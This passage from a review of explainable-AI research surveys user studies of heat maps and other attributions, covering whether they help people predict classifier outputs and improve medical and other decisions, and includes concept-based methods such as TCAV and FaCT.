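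- People have to answer every question. If they could skip some, an explanation that applied to very few cases would look better than it is.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tested explanations on bird photographs, handles the problem of true answers differently. It scores separately whether people picked the network's answer and whether they picked the right bird.

Someone may predict a network's outputs well without being able to say what it relies on. Forward simulation also doesn't test whether people know how to change an output, which is what a refused loan applicant wants to know. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) therefore adds a task in which users must change one attribute of a case so that the AI gives a different answer.

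### An experiment with a known rule

Baer and colleagues' 2026 experiment is the most direct test of how accurate a heat map must be for people to learn from it. Each participant saw a series of curves and predicted whether "the AI" would label each one Class A or Class B. Each curve had 200 points of random ups and downs, including a planted 30-point feature that was a peak in Class A and a valley in Class B. The feature's position was random, and the rest of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the heat map to know where to look. The map marked the place but did not show whether it contained a peak or a valley.

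The researchers recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and divided them into four groups. In one group, the highlighted region matched the planted feature exactly. For the other three, the researchers shifted the region sideways so that 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it overlapped with the feature. The maps otherwise looked alike. Participants predicted the class of 20 curves, with feedback after each, and then of 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give an accuracy of .5. Participants then described the pattern they thought the AI used.

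| Overlap with the true region | Participants | Mean accuracy | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower with 70 or 55 per cent overlap than with perfect maps. It hardly changed between 70 and 55 per cent, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a further drop of .10, or two more mistakes in 20. It remains unclear whether slight errors in a heat map matter, because the comparison between 100 and 85 per cent is compatible with anything from a loss of about .15 to a very small gain.

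Of the 51 people who saw perfect maps, 23 scored .8 or more and many of the others stayed near chance, so the average of .690 is not typical of the group. With 70 or 55 per cent overlap, nobody scored above .75. The less accurate maps therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, instead of making everyone slightly worse.

Only 14 of the 51 people with perfect maps said that the AI responded to peaks and valleys. Twelve of these 14 scored at least .8, so people who could name the pattern could usually use it. But 11 others scored as high without naming it. Nine described a different pattern, and two reported none. They may have learned to associate certain shapes with each class without being able to put this into words. Some people seem to have misunderstood the format. Across all four groups, 23 participants described only the heat map and not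 the curve underneath, for example by saying that the AI focused on the "hot areas".

People's impressions of their own understanding were misleading here too. In the group with 70 per cent overlap, 40 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group did little better than guessing.

Baer and colleagues used no real network; they generated the curves from a rule and presented the rule's answers as the output of an AI. This makes the result easier to interpret, because they knew what the correct map was and could make it less accurate without changing anything else. With a real network, people might fail because the map was wrong, because the network behaved erratically, or because the researchers had misjudged which maps were faithful.

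It also limits how widely the result applies. The simulated AI never made a mistake, and it used one simple feature in one place. All the inaccurate maps were wrong in the same way, whereas a real method might scatter its errors or consistently favour bright pixels. An overlap of 70 per cent therefore doesn't correspond to any particular score on a deletion test.

Every group saw a heat map, so the experiment can't show how much better a perfect map is than no map. It also can't show whether imperfect maps misled people or were only uninformative. For example, a map that covers just over half of a peak mainly marks one side of it, and someone who looked only there might reasonably conclude that the AI responds to upward or downward trends.

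### Photographs

Earlier experiments used real networks. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether an image classifier would detect the cat or horse in each of 14 photographs. Each photograph appeared beside 12 similar ones with the network's results: six correct detections, three missed animals and three false alarms. Half of the participants also saw LRP heat maps of these 12 examples, but nobody saw a heat map of the photograph they were making a prediction about.

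People who saw heat maps were right 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.1 per cent for those who didn't see them. The difference was only just statistically significant and amounts to less than one extra correct answer in 14. Showing the network's scores for its top ten classes made no significant difference.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger study, with 1,150 people and three tasks:

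- **Husky or wolf.** The network had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass, and was wrong on half of the photographs.
- **Leaves.** The network distinguished two plant families whose leaves people can't tell apart by overall shape.
- **Kit fox or red fox.** The network often confused the two species and was again wrong on half of the photographs.

Each participant did one task and saw five photographs at a time with the network's answers. Depending on the group, the photographs came with one of six kinds of heat map, a control map, or no map. The control map showed what tends to catch the eye, and software computed it without the network. After each set of five, participants predicted the network's answers for seven new photographs without any maps. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions after the third and last set.

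| Map during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Control map | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Gradient times input | 67.9 | 79.5 | 62.6 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

Heat maps helped a lot with the huskies and wolves, where Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no map over all three tests. The gains on leaves were smaller, and only the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were significantly better than no map. No method helped on the foxes. The best method also depended on the task, with the gradient among the least useful for huskies and wolves but among the most useful for leaves.

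Colin and colleagues then compared each method's usefulness with its score on a deletion test, the usual measure of faithfulness. The relationship was weak and, if anything, negative. Baer and colleagues found that more accurate maps led to better predictions, but they changed only the accuracy of the map, and by a large amount. The six methods that Colin and colleagues compared also differ in how smooth and detailed their maps are, and deletion tests are an unreliable measure of faithfulness. Faithfulness probably matters to users, but a small advantage on a deletion test doesn't show that a method will help them more.

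Later evidence is also mixed. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heat maps for images. The heat maps sometimes improved people's performance, but it was also quite common for them to make no difference or even make it worse. They helped more often in tasks about the AI, such as predicting its output, than in tasks about the image. The choice of heat-map method made surprisingly little difference.

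### Tables and text

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on two neural networks. One network used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other classified film reviews as positive or negative. Thirty-two students made 2,166 predictions, first without explanations and then with them. They predicted a network's output either for a given input (forward simulation) or for an altered version of an input whose original output they knew.

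LIME was the only method that clearly helped on the census data, raising accuracy by 11 percentage points from an average of about 71 per cent without explanations. On film reviews, its estimated effect was 1 point. With so few participants, both estimates are imprecise, and the true effect on reviews could plausibly be a gain or loss of several points.

Colin and colleagues object that people may have improved through practice, because this design showed them the same material twice. Practice alone is unlikely to explain LIME's result, though, because the students who saw the other four kinds of explanation had the same practice and none of those groups improved significantly on the census data.

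One test item shows how word attributions can fail. The network classified a review of a "bittersweet film" as positive. Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary" and changing two other words switched its answer to negative. LIME's explanation had suggested that these changes would hardly matter, because it gave each of its five top words a weight below .04, against a starting value of .91. Across all the kinds of explanation, only 7 of 13 responses correctly predicted the switch.

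More recent work supports the finding that attributions can help people predict outputs on tabular data. In experiments by Rawshan and colleagues, people could predict the output by adding up signed bars, so their performance once the bars were gone is a better test of what they had learned. Without the bars, people who had trained with attributions generally did better than people who had never seen any, except on the forest task. So some of what people learn from attributions carries over to new cases, but not reliably.

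### A game-playing program

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, studied a program that had learned a simple war game by trial and error. At each of 14 decision points, the program's tank had to attack one of the objects on a map. The 124 participants predicted each move before seeing it. They were all at a university, but none was studying computer science or had taken a course in AI.

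One group received no explanation. The second saw heat maps of the objects that most affected the program's estimates, and the third saw bars that divided the program's expected future score into parts, such as points for damaging enemy forts. The fourth saw both. At the end, participants described how the program made decisions, and the researchers graded the descriptions against four basic ideas, one of which was that the program tried to maximise its score.

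Only the group that saw both heat maps and reward bars described the program significantly better than the group that saw neither. Heat maps may still help without reward bars. Across all the groups, people who had seen heat maps gave somewhat better descriptions than people who hadn't, although the difference could be due to chance (p = .086). The two explanations also seem to have taught people different things. Of the 15 participants who noticed that the program changed its behaviour when its tank was nearly destroyed, 10 had seen heat maps. All eight who noticed that it overestimated the penalties for hitting its own side had seen reward bars.

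Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. At three of the 14 decision points, people who saw both explanations made the worst predictions and people who saw neither made the best. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to overload, because people with both explanations had to consider reward bars and up to four rows of heat maps. Some tried to consider all of it, while people without explanations used a simpler rule that happened to work, such as expecting the program to attack the weakest enemy.

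Hase and Bansal give another reason to doubt that more explanation is always better. They tested a combination of four kinds of explanation. Users rated the combination among the best, but it did not clearly improve users' predictions for either the census data or the film reviews.

### Language models

For language models, researchers often put attributions into words instead of colours, and use a second language model in place of a human participant. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) studied three small models that answered questions about short passages. A judge model saw a passage, a question and a small model's answer, then predicted that model's answer to a different question about the same passage. Using 1,204 pairs of questions, Hong and Roth measured how much the judge's predictions improved when it also saw an explanation of the original answer.

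| Explanation given to the judge | Change in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The word with the highest attribution | −1 to +1 |
| The sentence with the highest attribution | +10 to +17 |
| The model's own step-by-step reasoning | +18 to +24 |

The result for single words agrees with Hase and Bansal's finding that LIME's word weights did little to help people predict a model's output on film reviews. A word taken out of its sentence often doesn't show how the model used it. Even when a language model turned the attributions into more fluent explanations, they improved predictions by only about 2 points.

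Hong and Roth also gave the judge one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Reasoning from Llama, one of the three models, improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24 points and of the other two models' answers by 18 on average. Most of the large gain from step-by-step reasoning must therefore have come from information about the passage, for instance that it didn't contain the answer to the question, rather than about the model. A highlighted sentence may help in the same way, by drawing the judge's attention to the relevant part of the text.

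Experiments with artificial participants have a further weakness, because the participants can score well without an explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), language models standing in for people scored above .7 on several datasets without seeing any explanation or any example of the network's behaviour. They seem to have done this mainly by working out the correct label and assuming the network would give it. Explicitly telling them to simulate the network generally made their predictions worse. Hong and Roth reduce this problem by measuring only how much an explanation improves a model's predictions, but a model that improves may still be using the explanation differently from a person.

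Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that a language model's own explanations consistently helped both people and language-model judges predict its answers to follow-up questions. How much they helped depended heavily on how the researchers constructed those questions. The explanations were in words, so the result doesn't show that a heat map of the same prompt would help.

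### When does a heat map help?

Heat maps seem to be most useful when people can name what is in the highlighted region. In the husky task, the maps highlighted the background, and people could easily recognise snow in the next photograph. Two kinds of fox have the same parts, so highlighting a part is less informative. Colin and colleagues used software to estimate how similar the highlighted parts of the two classes looked, and found that the maps helped less when the parts looked more similar. This correlation is suggestive at best, because there were only three tasks and the fox task may have been harder for other reasons. But it fits the limitation described earlier, that heat maps show where the important region is but not what in it matters to the network.

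Alqaraawi and colleagues asked people which features the network responded to, and classified each answer by whether a heat map could highlight the feature, as it could with legs or ears but not with contrast or lighting. Features that a map could highlight made up 84 per cent of the answers from people who saw maps and 55 per cent from people who didn't. The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed than on how well they predicted what the network would do. If the network was sensitive to contrast, the maps may have drawn people's attention away from it.

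Feedback probably helps people connect a highlighted region with an output, but it was not always enough on its own. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, the group with perfect maps was reliably above chance by the seventh training curve. The other groups received the same feedback, but their averages never rose clearly above chance during training. In the war game, people saw the program's actual move every time but showed no sign of improving over 14 decisions. None of these experiments compared training with and without feedback, so it is uncertain how much feedback contributed.

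The third factor is how well people can predict the network's behaviour without the map. People tend to expect a network to be right, as Yang and colleagues' theory of heat maps also assumes. In Alqaraawi and colleagues' study, 67 per cent of participants' predictions were that the network would be right, although it was right on only 43 per cent of the photographs. Participants correctly predicted 79 per cent of its successes. The published averages imply that this figure was almost the same with and without heat maps, so nearly all of the maps' benefit came from photographs the network got wrong.

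Yang and colleagues' participants showed a similar pattern, and Müller's review found it to be common in tasks about the AI. A heat map therefore adds little if the network is nearly always right, and an average over all cases can hide that heat maps help people predict the network's errors. Even with heat maps, though, participants in both experiments predicted fewer than half of the network's mistakes.

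## Do heat maps lead to better decisions by the people who use them?

Experiments on decisions are harder to interpret than experiments on prediction. People usually see the heat map together with the network's advice, and the advice alone may improve or worsen their decisions.

### The advice and the map

Suppose doctors diagnose A₀ per cent of a set of scans correctly on their own, A₁ per cent when they also see an AI's diagnosis, and A₂ per cent when they see both the AI's diagnosis and a heat map. The effect of the AI's diagnosis is A₁ − A₀, and the effect of adding the heat map is A₂ − A₁. A study that measures only the total effect, A₂ − A₀, can't show whether the heat map contributed anything, though the total may be all that a hospital considering the software wants to know.

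The effect of the map also depends on whether the advice is right. If the AI is right in a share r of the cases, then

effect of the map = r · (effect when the advice is right) + (1 − r) · (effect when the advice is wrong).

Suppose a heat map makes an AI's advice more convincing whether or not the advice is right, so that it raises users' accuracy by 4 percentage points when the advice is right and lowers it by 10 points when the advice is wrong. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the map improves users' accuracy by 0.9 · 4 − 0.1 · 10 = 2.6 points. If the AI is right half the time, the same map lowers their accuracy by 3 points. The map has no net effect when the AI is right about 71 per cent of the time. Two experiments on the same kind of map can therefore have opposite results because one used a more accurate AI.

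The heat map in this example makes people less likely to reject correct advice (underreliance) but more likely to follow wrong advice (overreliance).

Many studies of doctors measure only the total effect of a program's output, including the heat map. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, tested a commercial program that checks chest X-rays for several abnormalities, including pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). When the program detects an abnormality, it displays a heat map over the suspicious region. Six doctors, three specialists and three residents, first judged each X-ray without help, then immediately saw it again with the program's output and gave a final diagnosis. CT scans provided the correct answers.

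The residents found 46.8 per cent of the pneumothoraces on their own and 57.3 per cent with the program. The specialists' detection rate hardly changed, but they correctly cleared 95.6 per cent of healthy lungs with the program, up from 90.9 per cent without it. These gains are useful, especially for patients whose collapsed lung a resident would otherwise have missed.

However, the heat map in this study was also the advice, because doctors could tell from it whether the program had found something and where. The study measured A₀ and A₂ but had no group for A₁, so the words "abnormality, right lung" alone might have helped just as much. The specialists may even have cleared more healthy lungs because no heat map appeared.

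### Which tasks gain?

Müller excluded several studies of this kind from the 2024 review of heat maps for images because they did not separate the benefit of the map from the benefit of the AI. Of the 68 remaining studies, 47 compared people who had heat maps with people who had none. Heat maps improved performance in 55 per cent of these studies, made no difference in 70 per cent and worsened it in 30 per cent. The figures add up to more than 100 because many studies found different effects in different conditions. They also don't measure the size of the effects, so Müller looked for patterns in the tasks instead.

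Heat maps rarely helped when people had to make a decision about the image itself, as a doctor does.

| Task | Effect of heat maps in the studies reviewed |
|---|---|
| Classifying everyday objects | No convincing benefit; the studies that found one compared people with chance |
| Estimating the age of a face | None |
| Telling apart similar birds or dogs | Mostly none, and a loss on images that were especially hard for the AI |
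| Diagnosing from medical images | Usually none |
| Recognising mines in sonar images | No gain in accuracy for experts |
| Choosing a chess move | One kind of map helped and two did harm |
| Learning to tell similar categories apart | Consistent benefit in a later test |

Müller's explanation is that a heat map helps if the hard part of the task is knowing where to look. People guessing someone's age already look at the face, and the hard part is estimating the age from the wrinkles. Someone learning to recognise wrens may not know that the eyebrow matters. They can learn this from a map that highlights it during training, then use it later without a map.

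Research on visual inspection supports this explanation. When people search for a target, as in luggage screening or mammography, correct highlights have consistently improved their performance. A heat map that marks a small tumour should help for the same reason. But Müller had to exclude the heat-map studies that tested this kind of search, so the heat maps' own contribution is hard to isolate in the task where they are most likely to help.

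Heat maps help people predict an AI's output mostly when the AI is wrong, but in tasks about the image itself, they helped only when the AI was right. This makes sense because a map that highlights snow may reveal that a husky classifier has gone wrong, but it won't help anyone identify the dog. In one medical study that Müller reviewed, heat maps improved doctors' diagnoses when the disease was present but also led them to diagnose it in healthy patients.

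In several of the studies, distorting the maps made little difference, and Müller suggests this is because the maps were irrelevant to the task. But in an experiment by Müller and colleagues on visual quality control, where people did need to find something, people shown misplaced highlights performed worse than people given no explanation. The highlights were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how often real methods misplace them.

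People who worked with an AI and its heat maps also usually did no better than the AI alone. In the few studies where they did better, people who saw no heat maps, or deliberately meaningless ones, often improved by a similar amount.

The review has weaknesses as a guide to professional decisions. Müller did not exclude studies for poor methods, and only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of people's performance. At least 62 per cent of the studies tested laypeople, and 9 per cent tested experts in the subject of the images.

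### Radiographers and a poor AI

Two studies of radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays and in some countries also interpret them, tried to separate the effect of the heat map from that of the AI's diagnosis by showing one after the other. The larger study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), tested 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers. Each participant viewed three X-ray examinations of a hand, arm or similar body part, drawn at random from a set of 21, and judged whether each image showed an abnormality. They then saw a heat map over the image and could revise their answer. Finally, they saw the AI's diagnosis for the whole examination, with its percentage confidence, and could revise again.

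The AI had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations, which came from a different hospital. Rainey and colleagues wanted to know what happens when such a system is used in a clinic. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Participants | AI's diagnosis | Image alone | After the heat map | After the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Right | 44.3 | 40.8 | 57.3 |
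| Students | Wrong | 59.0 | 53.3 | 49.4 |
| Qualified | Right | 50.5 | 52.6 | 65.2 |
| Qualified | Wrong | 68.6 | 65.5 | 64.3 |

Across all participants and cases, accuracy was 52.2 per cent with the image alone, 52.8 per cent after the heat map and 60.6 per cent after the diagnosis. The diagnosis clearly helped when it was right, but the heat map did not. On examinations that contained an abnormality, the heat map significantly lowered accuracy from 65.9 to 57.6 per cent, and the diagnosis then raised it to 72.4 per cent. When the AI was wrong, the students finished 9.6 points less accurate than they started and the qualified radiographers 4.3 points less accurate, although these losses could be due to chance.

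The experiment separates the two kinds of help but doesn't measure the effect of adding a map to a diagnosis (A₂ − A₁), because everyone saw the map first. They didn't yet know whether the AI considered the bone normal, and a bright patch is hard to interpret without that information. The same map might therefore have been more useful after the diagnosis.

The gain from the diagnosis is also less certain than it looks. Participants judged the heat maps one image at a time, but they judged the diagnosis after seeing every image in the examination. A fracture that is invisible from the front may be obvious from the side, so some of the improvement may come from the extra images. Participants also gave an answer after seeing all the images again but before seeing the diagnosis. Those answers could have shown how much the extra images helped, but Rainey and colleagues left them out of the analysis.

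The simpler explanation for the low accuracy is that participants used their own devices, and 43 per cent took part on a mobile phone. Radiographers with proper screens would presumably make fewer mistakes and might need less of either kind of help.

Students reported changing their minds after a heat map 23.5 per cent of the time, compared with 14.3 per cent for qualified radiographers. After the AI's diagnosis, the figures were 32.7 and 19.3 per cent. By the end, average trust in the AI, on a scale from 0 to 5, had fallen from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers, even though nobody had told them which answers were right.

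The other study, *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2024), recruited more experienced people, 12 radiographers with postgraduate training in writing diagnostic reports. Each interpreted 18 examinations with Grad-CAM maps and then saw the AI's diagnoses. On images where they saw an abnormality, they disagreed completely with the location the heat map highlighted 46 per cent of the time and agreed completely 22 per cent of the time. Yet the group's majority diagnosis matched the AI's on 26 of the study's 30 examinations.

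The AI often reached the diagnosis the radiographers thought was right while its heat map highlighted an area they thought was wrong. Grad-CAM's coarse grid may have blurred the location of a small fracture, the network may have relied on something other than the fracture, or the radiographers may have overlooked something. We can't tell from this study which explanations are right, because it had no independent diagnoses and treated the participants' majority opinion as correct.

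The heat maps hardly influenced these experts' decisions. In 216 responses, they said only twice that the AI's feedback would change their diagnosis, and 35 times that it might. But the more a map agreed with a radiographer's own view of where the abnormality was, the more the radiographer trusted the AI, with a correlation of 0.58. For agreement with the diagnosis, the correlation was 0.37. The experts seem to have used the heat map to judge the AI rather than to diagnose the patient. If so, an inaccurate map can make users trust a good AI less.

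### The evidence in favour

Nady, Salem and colleagues (2026) report the most impressive improvement, in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*. Three radiologists read 912 lung CT images, first without heat maps and then with Grad-CAM maps. Their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent, and their reading time fell by about a quarter.

A heat map should help with this task, because small nodules are easy to miss and the brightest point on the map lay within the area that radiologists had marked as the tumour about 91 per cent of the time. The maps missed or barely highlighted a tumour in only three to five images, and these tumours were typically less than 3 millimetres across.

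But every radiologist read each scan first without the map and then with it. A second look can reveal a mistake even without a map, and people read a familiar image faster than a new one. The improvement amounts to about 29 of 912 images, and the study had no second reading without maps to show how many of those the radiologists would have corrected anyway.

The maps may also have revealed the network's answer. Nady and colleagues' network misclassified 7 of the 912 images in its test set, so a radiologist who could infer its answer from the map and agreed with it would have been right more than 99 per cent of the time. The test images came from just 24 patients, so if the radiologists read the same images, they saw each patient's lungs dozens of times. Because the network was almost never wrong, the experiment also can't show whether a heat map protects people from bad advice.

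*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence from a better-designed study. In it, 125 radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees from ten countries looked for bleeding in the head CT scans of 50 patients. Each participant reviewed every case three times, in separate sessions and in random order: once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with its prediction and annotations on the scan. This design measures A₀, A₁ and A₂, and the random order prevents familiarity with the cases from favouring the annotations.

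Participants often rejected correct advice, particularly when they were uncertain, and this harmed their diagnoses more than accepting incorrect advice did. Annotations reduced this underreliance. They also improved performance and confidence, especially in difficult cases with bleeding. The reduction in underreliance is the clearest sign that the annotations themselves helped, since people can reject advice only if they receive it. Unlike the heat maps in the lung study, the annotations did not save time.

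An earlier experiment on chest X-rays, also led by Gaube, had broadly similar results. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) tested 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine and 106 radiologists. Annotations significantly improved the accuracy of the doctors who were not radiologists (p = .042). They did not clearly improve the accuracy of the radiologists (p = .12), who were already right in most cases and had little room to improve. The study could easily have missed a small benefit, because it had fewer participants than planned and each saw only eight patients, six of whom counted towards the results.

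These two studies support marking the relevant place on a scan, which isn't quite the same as supporting heat maps. An annotation can show where the bleeding is, which may be all that matters to a doctor in an emergency department, without showing what drove the network's output. But if a network relies on something other than the bleeding, a faithful heat map would highlight the wrong place, and these results give no reason to expect that such a map would help.

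Less experienced people seem both to benefit most from help and to be most at risk from it, since someone who can't yet judge a scan independently has little to check the AI against. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, only the residents detected significantly more cases with help, and in the brain-scan study novices in particular found annotated advice more useful than advice alone. But students also changed their minds most often when Rainey and colleagues showed them a poor AI.

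### When the map makes a wrong answer look right

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, studied what happens when an explanation accompanies a wrong answer to a question about a text. They first had 40 people produce 156 explanations of such answers, some by highlighting words in the text and some by writing. They then compared these with explanations from integrated gradients, ChatGPT and a version of LRP in an experiment with 136 other participants, some of whom saw no explanation. By design, half of the AI's answers were wrong.

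People without explanations scored higher than people who saw LRP maps, human highlights or ChatGPT's explanations, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The group that saw integrated-gradients maps scored highest, so the experiment doesn't show that highlighted text generally makes people worse at the task.

Participants who saw the integrated-gradients maps did best, but they gave the maps the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust. Across the experiment, participants who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with its explanations tended to score lower. Pafla and colleagues call this the dilemma of AI errors, because an explanation that people find helpful can make them more likely to accept a wrong answer.

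Pafla and colleagues suggest that people check whether the highlighted words match their own sense of what is relevant, and take a match as a reason to believe the answer. They call this explanation confirmation bias. For example, suppose a text says that engineers designed a bridge in 1890 and that it opened in 1894. Asked when the bridge opened, the AI answers "1890" and highlights "bridge" and "1890". These are sensible words to highlight for a question about a bridge's date, so a hurried reader may accept the answer. A map that highlighted a few scattered words would look worse, but it might prompt the reader to reread the text and notice the mistake.

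People make a similar comparison in Yang and colleagues' theory, but they use it to work out which label the network chose. Here they already know the network's answer and use the comparison to decide whether it is true. A network can rely on the right words and still give the wrong answer, so a sensible map is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

The experiment doesn't prove that confirmation bias caused the pattern. The AI was wrong half the time, so people who distrusted it had an advantage whatever they thought of the maps, as Pafla and colleagues acknowledge. If it had been right 95 per cent of the time, the most trusting participants might well have scored highest. Participants also rated explanations of right answers as more helpful than explanations of wrong ones, which is some sign that their impressions of the explanations were informative. But they may have been reacting to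 the answers, since a person who can see that an answer is wrong will probably rate its explanation poorly.

Müller's review contains similar findings about images. In several studies, heat maps made people agree with the AI more often without making them more accurate. In one, they increased agreement when the AI's confidence was low and reduced it when confidence was high, which is the opposite of what a user needs. In another, well-placed maps that were easy to interpret led people to accept the AI's answers whether or not those answers were right.

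### Is more trust an improvement?

Developers often present heat maps as a way to make doctors trust AI. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies of how explanations, including heat maps, affect practising clinicians' trust. Explanations increased trust in five studies, had no significant effect in three, and could either increase or reduce it in two, depending on the explanation. Clear and relevant explanations tended to increase trust, while complex or contradictory ones could reduce it. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias, and they mostly measured trust by asking clinicians about it.

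Even a reliable increase in trust would not show that decisions had improved. In one of the studies, on chemotherapy prescriptions, clinicians were more inclined to accept AI recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations didn't help them recognise incorrect recommendations. Another study by the same researchers found that some clinicians skipped the explanations because they seemed redundant or took too long to read, and others used them only to confirm what they already thought.

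Whether extra trust is harmful depends on how much people trusted the AI before. If doctors reject a lot of good advice, a map that makes all advice more convincing will improve their decisions on average, as long as the AI is right often enough. The doctors in the brain-scan study seem to have been in this situation. *Calibrating Reliance* (2026) found the same problem in simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six areas, including knee MRI and endoscopy. Participants gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice, and the advice raised their accuracy by only 2 percentage points. They ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice, and ignoring good advice did more damage.

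Other evidence favours leaving the explanation out. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 found that clinicians performed best when they saw only the AI's prediction. People relied more on the AI if they saw its explanation before making their own assessment. This conflicts with the brain-scan result, but the two studies may have differed in the kind of explanation, the difficulty of the cases and how ready the clinicians were to believe the AI.

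The *Nature Medicine* study suggests that software should make people commit to a diagnosis before it shows them the AI's output. This would probably reduce overreliance, but it may also make people less willing to accept good advice. The professionals in *Calibrating Reliance* and the 12 expert radiographers all diagnosed first. The professionals made too little use of the AI, and the radiographers almost never changed their minds. Neither study included a group that saw the AI's advice first, so it is unclear how much of their reluctance came from the order and how much from confidence in their own judgement.

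## Can an explanation of a neural network take the user's mental model into account?

The heat maps in these experiments did not depend on who was looking at them, but several research groups have built explanation methods that use information about the user. The simplest methods use only the set of words the user knows, while the most ambitious estimate what the user believes and predict how an explanation would change those beliefs.

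### Testing for the user's own concepts

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method that lets users test whether a network relies on a property, as long as they can illustrate it with pictures. For example, a user could test whether a classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras.

1. The user collects some pictures of striped things and some random pictures.
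2. Software runs both sets through the network and records the values of the neurons in one layer. It then fits a linear boundary between the two sets. The direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, is the concept activation vector v.
3. For each zebra photograph x, software computes how fast the zebra score h rises when the layer's values f(x) move in that direction: S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.
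4. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

In a layer with two neurons, v might be (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient for one photograph (2, −1). Then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so moving this photograph's activations slightly in the "striped" direction would raise its zebra score. If S is positive for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. The TCAV score doesn't depend on the size of S, so a concept that raises the zebra score only slightly in every photograph still gets the maximum of 1.

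Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard a concept unless its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer, this check removed a high score for "dotted" in zebras.

A TCAV score relates a named property to a whole class, while a heat map highlights regions of a single image. In principle, testing the properties "red" and "octagonal" would distinguish the two stop-sign classifiers that had identical heat maps.

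To check the method, Kim and colleagues wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions with different proportions of wrong captions. They tested what each network relied on by using pictures without captions, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. For example, all four networks recognised cabs mainly from the image. They then showed 50 people heat maps for two of the networks, made with integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, and asked how important the image and the caption were. People identified the more important one 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

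Nobody in that experiment saw a TCAV score, so although it shows that the heat maps failed, it doesn't show that people understand TCAV. More encouraging evidence comes from a network that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. TCAV indicated that the network's "mild" grade depended partly on a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, and the doctor who advised the researchers said she would like to tell it to give those aneurysms less weight. The explanation could contradict her expectation because both referred to the same named medical sign.

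The vector reflects whatever distinguishes the user's examples, which may not be what the user had in mind. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" concept, pinstripes came first. A user whose striped examples are all animals may partly be testing for animals. The user also has to think of the concept, which is why such methods did badly when Adebayo and colleagues tested them with unknown shortcuts.

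### Showing both the place and the property

Concept relevance propagation, the variant of LRP that draws a separate heat map for each filter, starts with the network's filters and leaves a person to name what each one detects. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) object that a single filter may not correspond to one recognisable concept. Their alternative changes the network, so it is not a post hoc explanation.

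FaCT inserts a sparse autoencoder, a component that describes a layer's activity at each position using at most 32 of several thousand learned patterns. The later layers receive only this description, and they are designed so that, for any given input, their output is a weighted sum of what they receive. The class score is therefore exactly the sum of the patterns' contributions. In one photograph of a school bus, a pattern for the colour yellow contributed 4.3 per cent of the score. Accuracy on ImageNet dropped by less than 3 per cent.

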